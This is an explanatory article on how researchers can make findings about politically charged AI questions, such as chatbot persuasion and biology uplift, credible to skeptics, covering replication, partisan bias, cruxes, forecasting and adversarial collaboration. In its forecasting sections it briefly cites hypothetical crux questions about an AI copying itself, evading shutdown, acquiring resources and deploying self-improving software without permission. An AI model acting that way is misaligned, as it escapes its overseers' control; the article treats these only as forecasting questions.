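# How to make research on politically charged AI questions credible to skeptics

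## Why people reject findings on charged AI questions

Some research questions about artificial intelligence (AI) have answers that help one political side or industry and embarrass another. Three come up often in public argument. The first is persuasion, or whether talking to a chatbot changes how people vote. Evidence that it does helps those who want limits on political uses of AI, while evidence that it doesn't helps the companies that sell chatbots and the campaigns that would like to use them. The second is biological uplift, which is how much better people with little training do at dangerous biology with AI than without it. A large improvement strengthens the case for restricting advanced models, and a small one helps developers who want to release them freely. The third is political slant, a systematic tendency of a model's answers to favour one side, by some stated measure. A finding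 that models lean left helps conservatives who accuse AI companies of bias, and a finding that they don't helps the companies.

Researchers who work on politically charged AI questions usually want their findings to be reliable, meaning likely to be true, and also accepted by people who dislike them. These goals are easy to confuse. Skeptics can reject the correct result of a careful trial or be persuaded by a slick trial whose result is wrong.

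### Four grounds for rejection

In an invented example, a team reports that ten minutes with a chatbot raised support for a candidate by three percentage points. One critic might say that the team steered the analysis by asking about the candidate in six ways and reporting only the one that showed a change. Another might say that the team measured the wrong thing, since ticking a box in a paid questionnaire is not the same as voting. A third might say that the team has a stake in the result because an AI company paid for the work. Other readers may reject the finding just because they dislike the conclusion.

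Skeptics may object that researchers steered the result, measured the wrong thing, or had a stake in the outcome, and each objection needs a different remedy. Whether researchers steered the result is a factual question that a record of their original plan can often settle. Honest researchers can still measure the wrong thing, and being open about the analysis doesn't fix this. A stake in the outcome is a reason to suspect an error but isn't evidence of one, and it can favor unexpected results. For example, a company that markets itself as careful may gain from an alarming finding.

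People who reject a finding because they dislike it rarely admit this, and instead raise one of the other complaints. In *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results*, a review of how people read evidence, the psychologist Robert MacCoun (1998) describes a habit of shooting the messenger, in which observers attribute an unwelcome result to the investigator's character. Some judge that character by the choice of topic alone. MacCoun adds that calling a judgment biased is much easier than showing that it is, and that the accuser may be the biased one.

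### How chance and choice produce false findings

Readers need some statistics to understand the charge of steering. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to get either a treatment, such as a conversation with a chatbot, or something else, so the two groups differ only by the treatment and chance. The effect size is the difference between the groups' outcomes. Researchers state it in natural units, such as percentage points, or on a common scale, such as the correlation coefficient r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.

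The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the treatment had no effect, an assumption statisticians call the null hypothesis. By convention, a result is statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the finding is wrong, which also depends on how plausible the claim was before the study.

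The 5% threshold limits the chance of a false positive in a single test. Suppose the treatment does nothing and a team runs ten independent tests. Each has a 95% chance of correctly finding no effect, so the chance that all ten do is 0.95^10, or about 60%. That leaves about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Outcomes measured on the same people are usually correlated, which lowers this figure somewhat, but it stays well above the 5% that a reader of the published test would assume.

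Researchers have to make choices that have more than one defensible answer, such as which participants to exclude, which outcome to treat as the main one and what to adjust for. In a study of political slant, they also choose which questionnaire to give the model, how to word the prompt and what to do when the model refuses to answer. Methodologists call these choices researcher degrees of freedom. P-hacking is trying analyses until one gives a significant result. Few teams set out to run ten tests and hide nine, but researchers can p-hack without knowing it, so critics should be careful how they talk about it. MacCoun suspects that the public assumes fraud or advocacy when a finding looks suspicious, whereas psychologists think most biased handling of evidence is unintentional.

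Publication bias can mislead readers even when every research team is disciplined. If twenty teams each run one honest test for an effect that doesn't exist, on average one will get a false positive. If journal editors prefer positive results, that may be the only result published.

### What happened when researchers repeated the studies

Researchers can check how much this matters in practice by repeating published studies. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported the result that did most to set off reform in psychology. Its 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from three leading journals, using the original materials where they could and sending their plans to the original authors for review. While 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, 36% of the replications did. The average effect size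 fell by half, from r = 0.40 to r = 0.20.

Replication teams chose from a pool of eligible papers, and a critique published by Heterodox Academy, an association of academics that campaigns for viewpoint diversity, pointed out that they might have picked the ones they already doubted. The criticism is fair, since the project claimed only a "quasi-random" sample, drawn from a single year.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, a much broader study published in *Nature* in April 2026, answers much of this objection. It started from a random sample of papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals across business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. Some selection remains, because replications went ahead only where they were feasible. The teams tested 274 claims from 164 papers, with samples large enough that the typical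 replication had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The replications gave a significant result in the same direction for 49.3% of the papers, no significant effect for 40.4%, and a significant result in the opposite direction for 9.7%. The median effect fell from r = 0.25 in the original studies to r = 0.10 in the replications.

Economics papers replicated about as often as psychology papers. Business, economics and psychology were the three fields with more than 20 replicated papers, and their success rates were all between 42.5% and 49%. The study also found new evidence of publication bias. The researchers extracted every claim, significant or not, from 200 papers, and 2,747 of the 3,066 claims (nearly 90%) were statistically significant.

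The replication rate of "about half" depends on what counts as success. The researchers applied thirteen criteria, and the rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. A failed replication also does not prove the original wrong, since the second study may differ from the first in some way that matters, and replicating only positive results guarantees some shrinkage in the measured effects. Still, the record gives readers reason to treat a lone significant finding in social science as roughly a coin flip, and to expect the true effect to be smaller than the published one, whether or not they dislike the conclusion.

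### How partisans judge evidence

People do sometimes reject findings because they dislike them, and psychologists have measured this. In the classic experiment, reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 undergraduates, half firm supporters of the death penalty and half firm opponents. Every student read about two fictitious studies, one finding that capital punishment deters murder and the other finding that it does not. One study compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted it. The experimenters varied which method went with which result, so neither camp could have a consistent methodological reason for preferring its own side's study.

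Each side still thought the study that supported its view was better conducted. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points higher than its rival, and opponents rated the anti-deterrence study 1.8 points higher. The written comments show this more clearly than the ratings. MacCoun recounts that one supporter praised the careful selection of states when the comparison of states found deterrence, while another supporter complained of "too many flaws in the picking of the states" when the same comparison found none. Edwards and Smith (1996) later found part of the reason, which is that people spend longer on arguments they disagree with and judge them weaker.

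Lord and colleagues also reported that, after reading the same mixed evidence, supporters of the death penalty said they had become more favourable to it and opponents said they had become less so. If people generally reacted this way, every new study on a charged question would drive the two sides further apart.

Backlash of this kind is not the general rule. The 1979 experiment had no comparison group, and it asked students to describe how their views had changed instead of measuring them before and after. Guess and Coppock (2018) fixed both problems in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* They randomly assigned 287 supporters and 395 opponents of the death penalty to read pairs of reports, ranging from two that found deterrence to two that found the reverse. In both groups, belief in deterrence moved in the direction of the evidence, with a gap of about one point on a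 seven-point scale between the two extreme conditions. Across this experiment and two others, on gun control and the minimum wage, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction of the information, though only 11 were statistically significant. These averages can still hide a few people whose views hardened against the evidence.

In an online appendix (2020), Guess and Coppock looked separately at the 118 people who had read one report from each side, as the students in the 1979 study did. The results matched the original ones almost exactly. The quality ratings were lopsided in the same way, and the two sides again reported moving further apart. So the two studies' conclusions differ because the 1979 study had no comparison group, not because people have changed since the 1970s.

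Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, also described genuine polarization as real but infrequent. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, tested for it where it should be strongest. They asked participants which political issue mattered most to them, then had GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, write arguments against each person's position. Vitriolic arguments polarized participants, but civil ones had no measurable polarizing effect.

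The lopsided ratings, by contrast, are nearly universal. Ditto et al. (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, pooled 51 experiments on partisan bias and found an average effect of r = 0.245, similar for liberals and conservatives. Dolan (2025), in *Are conservatives more rigid thinkers?*, reports that rival researchers jointly tested which side updates less on evidence. Conservatives and ideological extremists updated less, but the differences were very small. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026), a two-wave survey experiment with American adults, found that the bias was strongest when people held a view as a matter of moral conviction, but that it hardly affected their general attitudes to science.

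Together, these results mean a person can call a study shoddy and still move towards its conclusion. Anyone who judges a study's credibility by asking partisans to grade its methods will overestimate how much they reject its findings.

Researchers disagree about whether people are biased when they grade a study harshly for contradicting their beliefs. Someone with good reasons for a belief has some reason to doubt a study that contradicts it. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, argue that the data fit two explanations equally well: people may be defending their side, or they may want to be accurate but differ over which evidence is credible. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, show that people can polarize even when they read the evidence without bias.

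*Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022) reports four experiments, with 4,010 people, that tested whether people reject findings because they dislike them. Some participants graded a study's methods before seeing its result, so the result could not sway them, and others graded the methods afterwards. Participants who knew that the result went against their politics gave the same study lower grades than people with the same politics who graded it without knowing the result. This lowering of grades was more evident than any raising of grades for welcome results. What participants wished to be true and what they already expected each had a separate effect. So dislike explains some of the rejection. Rejection that comes from prior expectations is harder to fault, and distrust of the researchers can badly damage a finding's credibility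 even among people who don't dislike the finding.

### What distrust does to a good study

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much. A reader gives some claim a 10% chance of being true. A study then reports a positive result, and studies of this kind do so 80% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false. The result is four times likelier if the claim is true. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the reader's belief should rise to

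0.10 × 0.80 ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 31%.

A second reader starts from the same 10% but thinks there is an 80% chance that the study was biased, and that a biased study reports a positive result 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true. For this reader, the chance of a positive report is 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 88% if the claim is true and 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 76% if it is false. Because these chances are so close, the report raises the reader's belief only to about 11%.

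The second reader has reasoned correctly and may have no objection to the conclusion. A bigger sample wouldn't help much, because it reduces chance error, and this reader distrusts the people who ran the study. Even if the study were infallible when honest, the reader's belief would still end at only about 12%. A negative result from the same team would have more effect, cutting belief from 10% to about 5%, because a study rigged to come out positive seldom reports the opposite.

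Adversarial collaboration (a study run jointly by researchers who expect different results), preregistration (a dated public record of what a study will test), many-analyst studies (in which separate teams analyse the same data) and independence from interested funders all work on the reader by lowering that suspicion. Whether real doubters respond as the formula says they should is a separate empirical matter. But the formula does show how far suspicion has to fall before belief moves much:

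| Reader's estimate that the study was biased | Belief after a positive result |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 50% | 15% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 0% | 31% |

Getting a hostile reader from 80% suspicion down to 50% buys four percentage points of belief. Removing the last 20% buys ten.

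## Agreeing on the question and recording predictions before the result

A critic who says that a study measured the wrong thing is hard to answer once the results are out, because everyone knows which measure favors whom. Agreement is easier before the data exist, when researchers can meet with the people most likely to dispute the result and write down exactly what the study will estimate, which answers would change anyone's mind, how large an effect would have to be to matter, and what each side expects to find.

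### Writing down the estimand

The estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including which effect, on whom, and compared with what. The question "Does AI help novices with dangerous biology?" doesn't specify one. Two studies from February 2026 chose different estimands and give opposite impressions, so a campaigner for restrictions and a developer who opposes them can each cite a real result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that access to AI models made no significant difference to how many novices completed a sequence of three tasks during eight weeks in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, and AI helped them substantially.

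The question has to specify the comparison as well as the task. Both groups in the laboratory trial could search the internet, so the trial estimated what AI adds to a search engine, which is less than what it would add for people without one. Researchers also have to decide how to count people who quit. When Hong and colleagues included everyone they had randomised, the AI group's lead at growing human cells fell just short of significance (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the lead was significant (p = 0.025). Both analyses are legitimate, but a team that hasn't said beforehand which one it will use can choose the result it prefers.

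Researchers studying persuasion also have to choose an outcome and a comparison. They might measure what people say five minutes after a chat or how those people vote a month later, and they might compare the chatbot with no message or with an ordinary campaign leaflet.

### Finding and scoring cruxes

Both sides can agree on an estimand and still not care about the answer. They also need a crux, a question whose answer would move two disagreeing people closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict, has developed ways to score cruxes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) used two scores in a project on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

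The value of information measures how far a person expects an answer to shift their own belief. In an example from the report, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and says that if this happened she would raise her estimate to 28%. Her other answer follows from these three, because her two possible future beliefs, weighted by their chances, have to average out to what she believes now:

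0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × x = 20%, so x ≈ 15.7%.

Alice therefore expects to move by 0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3, or about 5.6 percentage points.

Rosenberg and colleagues measured the shift on a logarithmic scale instead, since they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often means more than a change from 15% to 18%. If p is the present belief and q the belief after an answer, the size of the shift is

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

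The value of information is the average of D over the two answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. The project divided this by the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens, to make the number easier to interpret. Alice's question scores about 2%, which would put it among the better questions the project found.

The value of discrimination measures how much closer two people can expect their views to be once they both know the answer to a question. It can be negative, because some answers increase disagreement. The report gives the example of two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael, and the question of whether evaluators will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

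| | Blake (skeptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A finding would widen the gap to 30.3 points, and the absence of one would narrow it to 19.2. The researchers took the geometric mean of the pair's odds of a finding, which gives a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than today. On the logarithmic scale, the disagreement is expected to fall by 5.35%, and this was among the best cruxes in the project.

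Another of the report's illustrations has a much better crux. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both think extinction is 90% likely if AI sets off explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, with Alice at 1% and Bob at 44%. Finding out whether it happens would remove 99% of their disagreement. So the questions worth funding are those where the two sides agree on what each answer would mean but disagree about which answer to expect. Blake and Yael also disagreed about what the answer would mean, since evidence that would raise Yael's estimate by almost eight points would barely change Blake's.

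### The smallest effect that matters

Even when both sides agree on a good crux, they can still disagree about what the result means if it is small or imprecise. The laboratory trial's estimate was compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. If both sides had agreed beforehand that a doubling would matter for policy, they would have to call that result inconclusive. If they had agreed that only a fivefold rise would matter, the same result would be good evidence against a rise that large.

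The threshold also determines how large the study must be. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in the trial. By the usual formula, a team that wants an 80% chance of detecting a doubling needs about 300 people in each group, while a few dozen per group are enough to detect a fivefold rise. The trial had 76 in one group and 77 in the other. People who expect to dislike a finding of harm have a reason to set the threshold high, and their opponents have a reason to set it low, so it helps to derive it from a consequence both sides accept, such as the margin in recent close elections.

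### Forecasts and conditional forecasts

Last, both sides write down what they expect. The economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt made the general case for doing this in *Predict Science to Improve Science* (2019). People who have seen a result tend to think they knew it all along, and a dated forecast shows whether they did. Forecasts also make null results more interesting, because finding no effect is surprising if experts had predicted a large one. And a team that can test only some of its ideas can ask forecasters which look promising.

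DellaVigna and Pope had already tried this on a large scale in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), which asked 208 academic experts to predict how much effort online workers would put into a dull task under 15 different incentives. The average forecast came close to the results and beat 96% of the individual forecasters. Academic rank, citations and field were unrelated to accuracy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a survey by Rhys (2023) that asked people to forecast the effects of development programs two to nine years on. On one measure, superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, did better than academics, because they more often gave ranges that contained the actual effects. A research team that wants a useful benchmark should probably average many forecasts rather than rely on one eminent expert.

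A conditional forecast states, before the result is known, what a person will believe if the result comes out a given way. A critic who has written "if the effect is below one point, I will halve my estimate of the danger" will find it awkward to call the study worthless if the measured effect is half a point.

People can read a conditional question in two ways, so its wording needs care. When asked how worried they would be if the government passed strict AI rules, some will consider only the effect of the rules, which is presumably to lower the risk. Others will infer that the government must have seen something alarming. Rosenberg and colleagues think most of their participants answered in the second way, so we can't tell from the forecasts whether anyone thought the rules themselves were good or bad. A person's answers also have to be consistent with each other. Someone who gives an event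 a 10% chance, and catastrophe a 50% chance if it happens, can't put the overall chance of catastrophe at 1%, because the event alone contributes 5%. The researchers checked 647 sets of forecasts for this kind of error and dropped 13 that were impossible or implausible.

### Two months of argument about AI risk

The Institute became interested in cruxes because of a 2022 tournament, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Specialists and superforecasters argued for four months about threats to humanity, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Some readers objected that the superforecasters had never been properly exposed to the arguments, or that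 the experts weren't the right ones.

Rosenberg and colleagues ran a project in April and May 2023 to test those objections. They recruited eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people concerned about AI risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. The two groups debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with one person from the other side, usually with a moderator. The pair had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Participants and researchers produced about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each and four that they spent about an hour on each.

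The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The skeptics also had a reading list on the dangers of AI and three question sessions with experts on AI risk. This made the project a good test of whether exposure to the case for concern is enough to persuade skeptics.

The two groups remained far apart. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of those six attributed the change to events outside the project. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

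The question about evaluators finding dangerous abilities was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The median skeptic gave such a finding a 1% chance and would have responded by raising their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance. Since both groups thought the finding unlikely, most of the expected agreement comes from the case where evaluators find nothing by 2030 and the concerned group lowers its estimate of the risk slightly, to about 23%. The runner-up, which was the strongest crux for only seven pairs, was whether an AI would, without being asked, write software that is better at writing AI software and deploy it without permission.

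Several popular topics of public debate were nearly useless as cruxes. The median person in both groups would not have changed their view on learning that American growth had averaged 4% a year, that the government required testing of AI systems, or that AI had become a partisan issue. Striking progress can also fail as a crux. A question about whether an AI would out-forecast a team of ten superforecasters in 2030 scored close to zero for both groups, and something similar has nearly happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI forecasters matched ten professionals, within the margin of error.

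Each group's most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would have lowered its estimate from 25% to 6% if three of five named AI safety researchers halved their own. The median skeptic would not have changed theirs, which made this the most divisive question in the set. Even the best crux had a similar weakness, because two skeptics suspected that safety organisations have reasons to report dangerous abilities on a technicality. A crux is less useful when either side distrusts whoever decides the answer, so researchers should pick one whose outcome a neutral person can check.

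Misunderstanding isn't a good explanation for why the forecasts moved so little, because each group could list the other's main arguments in roughly the terms the other would use. The definition of catastrophe explains a little. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that extinction is far less likely than other terrible outcomes, and that focusing on it could mislead. When the researchers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity, the concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%, closer in relative terms but still far apart. The time horizon explains more. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics put a 30% chance on some very bad outcome from AI, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the skeptics expected this by 2450.

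Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the rest of the disagreement to differences in general outlook. The skeptics distrusted long chains of theory and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Also, someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, so no question can have a large expected effect on that forecast in percentage points.

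A weaker explanation in the report is that people who disagree a lot probably have no single decisive question between them, since if they had one they would already disagree less. The example of Alice and Bob contradicts this, because they are 39 points apart and one fact would settle nearly all of their disagreement. The 250 ideas may instead have left out the right question.

The project also gives reasons to be careful with conditional forecasts. Researchers asked participants how two escalating disasters caused by AI before 2030 would affect their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. When concerned participants had ten minutes to answer, their median estimate rose to 37%. When they were asked again and given an hour, it was 17%, lower than the group's starting point. The concerned participants also rarely expected new policies to change their estimates much, but several then lowered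 their estimates because of new attention from policymakers. A single probability may also be the wrong thing to ask for. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares the problem to a die with one face that certainly has a star and three that might. The chance of rolling a star is somewhere between 1/6 and 4/6, and a single figure hides that range. Researchers can partly address this by asking for ranges.

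AI models may make conditional forecasts easy to produce without making them trustworthy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects such forecasts from AI models, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists conditional questions first among the things AI forecasters have yet to show they can do.

### Predicting a laboratory trial

The Institute's other project asked for predictions that people could check within months. While the laboratory trial of AI and novices was under way, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each trial group would complete the three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

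| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were the furthest off. But the samples were small, and none of the four differences between groups of forecasters that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant.

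These forecasts guard against hindsight, which is the use DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt had in mind. Without them, anyone could have said afterwards that a chatbot obviously can't teach people to handle pipettes. They also show that averaging doesn't remove an error the forecasters share, since the median forecast was wrong in the same way.

The trial showed that the tasks were harder than most people thought, and the forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI. But the trial was too small to show that they were wrong about AI's relative benefit. Their medians imply that AI would multiply success by about 2.25, and the trial's margin of error extends to 2.6.

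The researchers also asked respondents to estimate the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, they told the respondents the trial's results and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the middle half of the forecasts covered a notably smaller range.

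Respondents also made conditional forecasts about a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of the AI group succeeded against 5% of the others, the median respondent would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7%. If half of the novices succeeded, that would rise to 1.3%. The forecast risk increases with the success rate, as it should, and stays fairly modest, which makes sense for people who think laboratory skill is one of several things a novice would need to cause an epidemic.

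### Do data move people where argument does not?

The projects' numbers provide weaker evidence than they seem to that two months of argument left the camps apart while one trial brought forecasters together.

In the argument project, six of eleven concerned participants (55%) lowered their estimates. After the trial, 40% of respondents lowered theirs. The concerned group's median fell by a fifth and the outbreak median by a third. This difference is modest and comes from small samples, and rounding in the outbreak figures could change it. Outside events contributed to the first fall and may have contributed to the second, since the surveys were three months apart.

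The groups weren't comparable either. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people because they disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred and measured whether the two camps' views converged, whereas Parry and colleagues surveyed a mixed group without camps and measured the overall spread of its answers. People forecasting an outbreak in 2028 had just seen a trial of a closely related skill, while nothing that happened in the spring of 2023 could have provided much evidence about the year 2100. People who have defended a position on a forum for eight weeks also have more to lose by giving it up than people who fill in a survey.

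The most awkward difference is that respondents in the trial survey also saw one another's forecasts before they answered again, which could narrow the spread without any data. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that fully rational people who start from the same assumptions, and who know each other's estimates and each other's rationality, can't go on disagreeing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, which sets out the result, notes that real people seldom start from the same assumptions. They may still move towards the middle when they see that they are outliers. But participants in the argument project also saw each other's forecasts, with the reasons for them, and didn't change their own. So seeing other people's forecasts isn't always enough to narrow the spread, though it may work better on those who have no reason to distrust the others' judgment.

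Research on other topics doesn't support a sharp line between data and argument. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* cites earlier experiments in which discussing the evidence with an AI substantially and durably lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories. The AI made arguments, but they included facts that participants probably hadn't seen before. New data also don't reliably settle disputes between scientists. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of researchers who had run studies jointly with their opponents, about 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated.

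The skeptics in the argument project said that demonstrations would change their views and theory would not, and their conditional forecasts are consistent with this. That isn't proof, because people in the same project mispredicted their own reactions. A better test would randomly assign forecasters to see the trial's result, the other forecasts, both or neither, and would need far more than 65 people. It should also compare each person's conditional forecast with what that person later says. A repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models would be a good occasion for this test, because the respondents have already recorded what they would believe.

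## How adversarial collaboration works and what it has achieved

Even after researchers agree on a question and write down their forecasts, a skeptic can object to whoever runs the study. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents address this objection by designing, running and publishing the study together. They usually appoint a neutral arbiter, whom both sides trust, to settle disputes.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration" and took part in several of the best-known examples. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman presented the method as new in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). After the psychologist Edwin Locke pointed out that he and two colleagues had done much the same in 1988, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman conceded in an *Erratum* (2001) that the method, "though good, is not new".

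### The procedure

Mellers and colleagues published a protocol that they had revised because of their own mishaps, and most later projects follow something like it.

The organisers start by choosing adversaries who have publicly committed to conflicting predictions, because readers on each side will ask who represented them. The adversaries must also be able to work with an opponent. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Calvin Isch, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark collected advice from people who had taken part in such collaborations, and many of them recommended a mix of career stages. Senior researchers have a stake in the dispute and will make sure the study represents their view fairly, while junior researchers are less committed to a theory and are well placed to analyse the data.

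The two sides then appoint the arbiter. Mellers and colleagues give this person control of the data and the casting vote on where to publish. If one side stops cooperating, the arbiter can publish with the other and report what happened. Arbiters who spoke to Isch, Tetlock and Clark had also paused heated meetings, negotiated with each side in separate email threads and chased busy people about deadlines.

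Before collecting any data, all the collaborators sign an agreement to publish whatever the result. The agreement should also cover authorship, deadlines and what happens if someone leaves. Without it, the side that dislikes the result can stall until the project is abandoned, and readers will never learn that the study took place.

The adversaries next design the study together. Each side has to accept the measures and the comparison as a fair test of its own claim, and most of the arguing is about this. If one side doubts the other's unpublished data, the first study should include a replication. Mellers and colleagues also advise everyone to accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and to let each side propose one more experiment afterwards. People think of many good objections to a study once they have seen a result they dislike, and the extra experiment lets them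 test one.

Each side then records its forecasts and conditional forecasts, including how it would interpret an unwelcome result, and the arbiter keeps them.

The analysis should be blinded where possible. In a simple version, someone outside the analysis relabels the treatment and control groups as A and B, and the analyst finishes before learning which is which. One arbiter in the survey blinded herself this way and wrote up the results before checking which group was which. Another approach is to keep the adversaries away from the data altogether.

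Finally, the team writes one article covering the methods, the results and whatever conclusions everyone accepts. If they still disagree, each side adds a signed statement of a length fixed in advance.

### Early cases in psychology and economics

Locke's 1988 project is still one of the clearest successes. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, who both studied motivation at work, disagreed about whether people try harder to reach goals they helped set. Latham thought taking part made little difference to commitment or performance, and Erez thought it mattered. Both had experiments to support their views, according to *It was science at its best*, a retrospective from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. Latham and Erez reviewed each other's studies and then designed a series of experiments together, with Locke as mediator.

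The dispute turned out to stem mainly from how the experimenters assigned goals. Erez's had announced them curtly, while Latham's had given people a reason for them. Goals that came with a reason worked about as well as goals that people had helped to set, and curt orders worked worse. Latham and Erez both signed the article that reported this. But their dispute suited the method unusually well, because its main cause was something an experimenter could vary.

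Kahneman's adversarial collaboration with Ralph Hertwig was harder. In the Linda problem, people read about a bright, outspoken woman who campaigned against discrimination as a student. Many then judge that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought that people make this error, called the conjunction effect, because they judge by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist. Hertwig thought that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as bank tellers plus feminists, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" means both groups. On that reading, people are right to give a larger number for "bank tellers and feminists" than for "bank tellers".

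Hertwig and Kahneman compared this wording with clearer ones in a study with Barbara Mellers, who served as arbiter and collected the data. Different groups of students estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each description. Hertwig predicted that the error would disappear with "and are", while Kahneman predicted that it would persist. Both expected it to disappear with "who are".

| Average estimate, out of 100 women like Linda | Experiment 1: one other category to estimate | Experiment 2: no other category | Experiment 3: five other categories, ranked first |
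|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers "and" feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers "and are" feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers "who are" feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

In the first experiment, the error appeared with all three wordings, so both men were wrong about "who are". Each then proposed another experiment. Hertwig removed the unrelated category, and the error disappeared with the clearer wordings. Kahneman added five categories and asked students to rank them, and the error returned.

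Each man's own experiment supported him and, published alone, would have seemed to refute the other man. Together, the two experiments suggest that the error depends partly on whether people are comparing the description with something else, which nobody had predicted. Kahneman wrote afterwards that two of the three experiments had conclusively rejected Hertwig's explanation, but that the other had completely surprised him. Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one factor but thought it was too early to dismiss it. They reported that they still disagreed.

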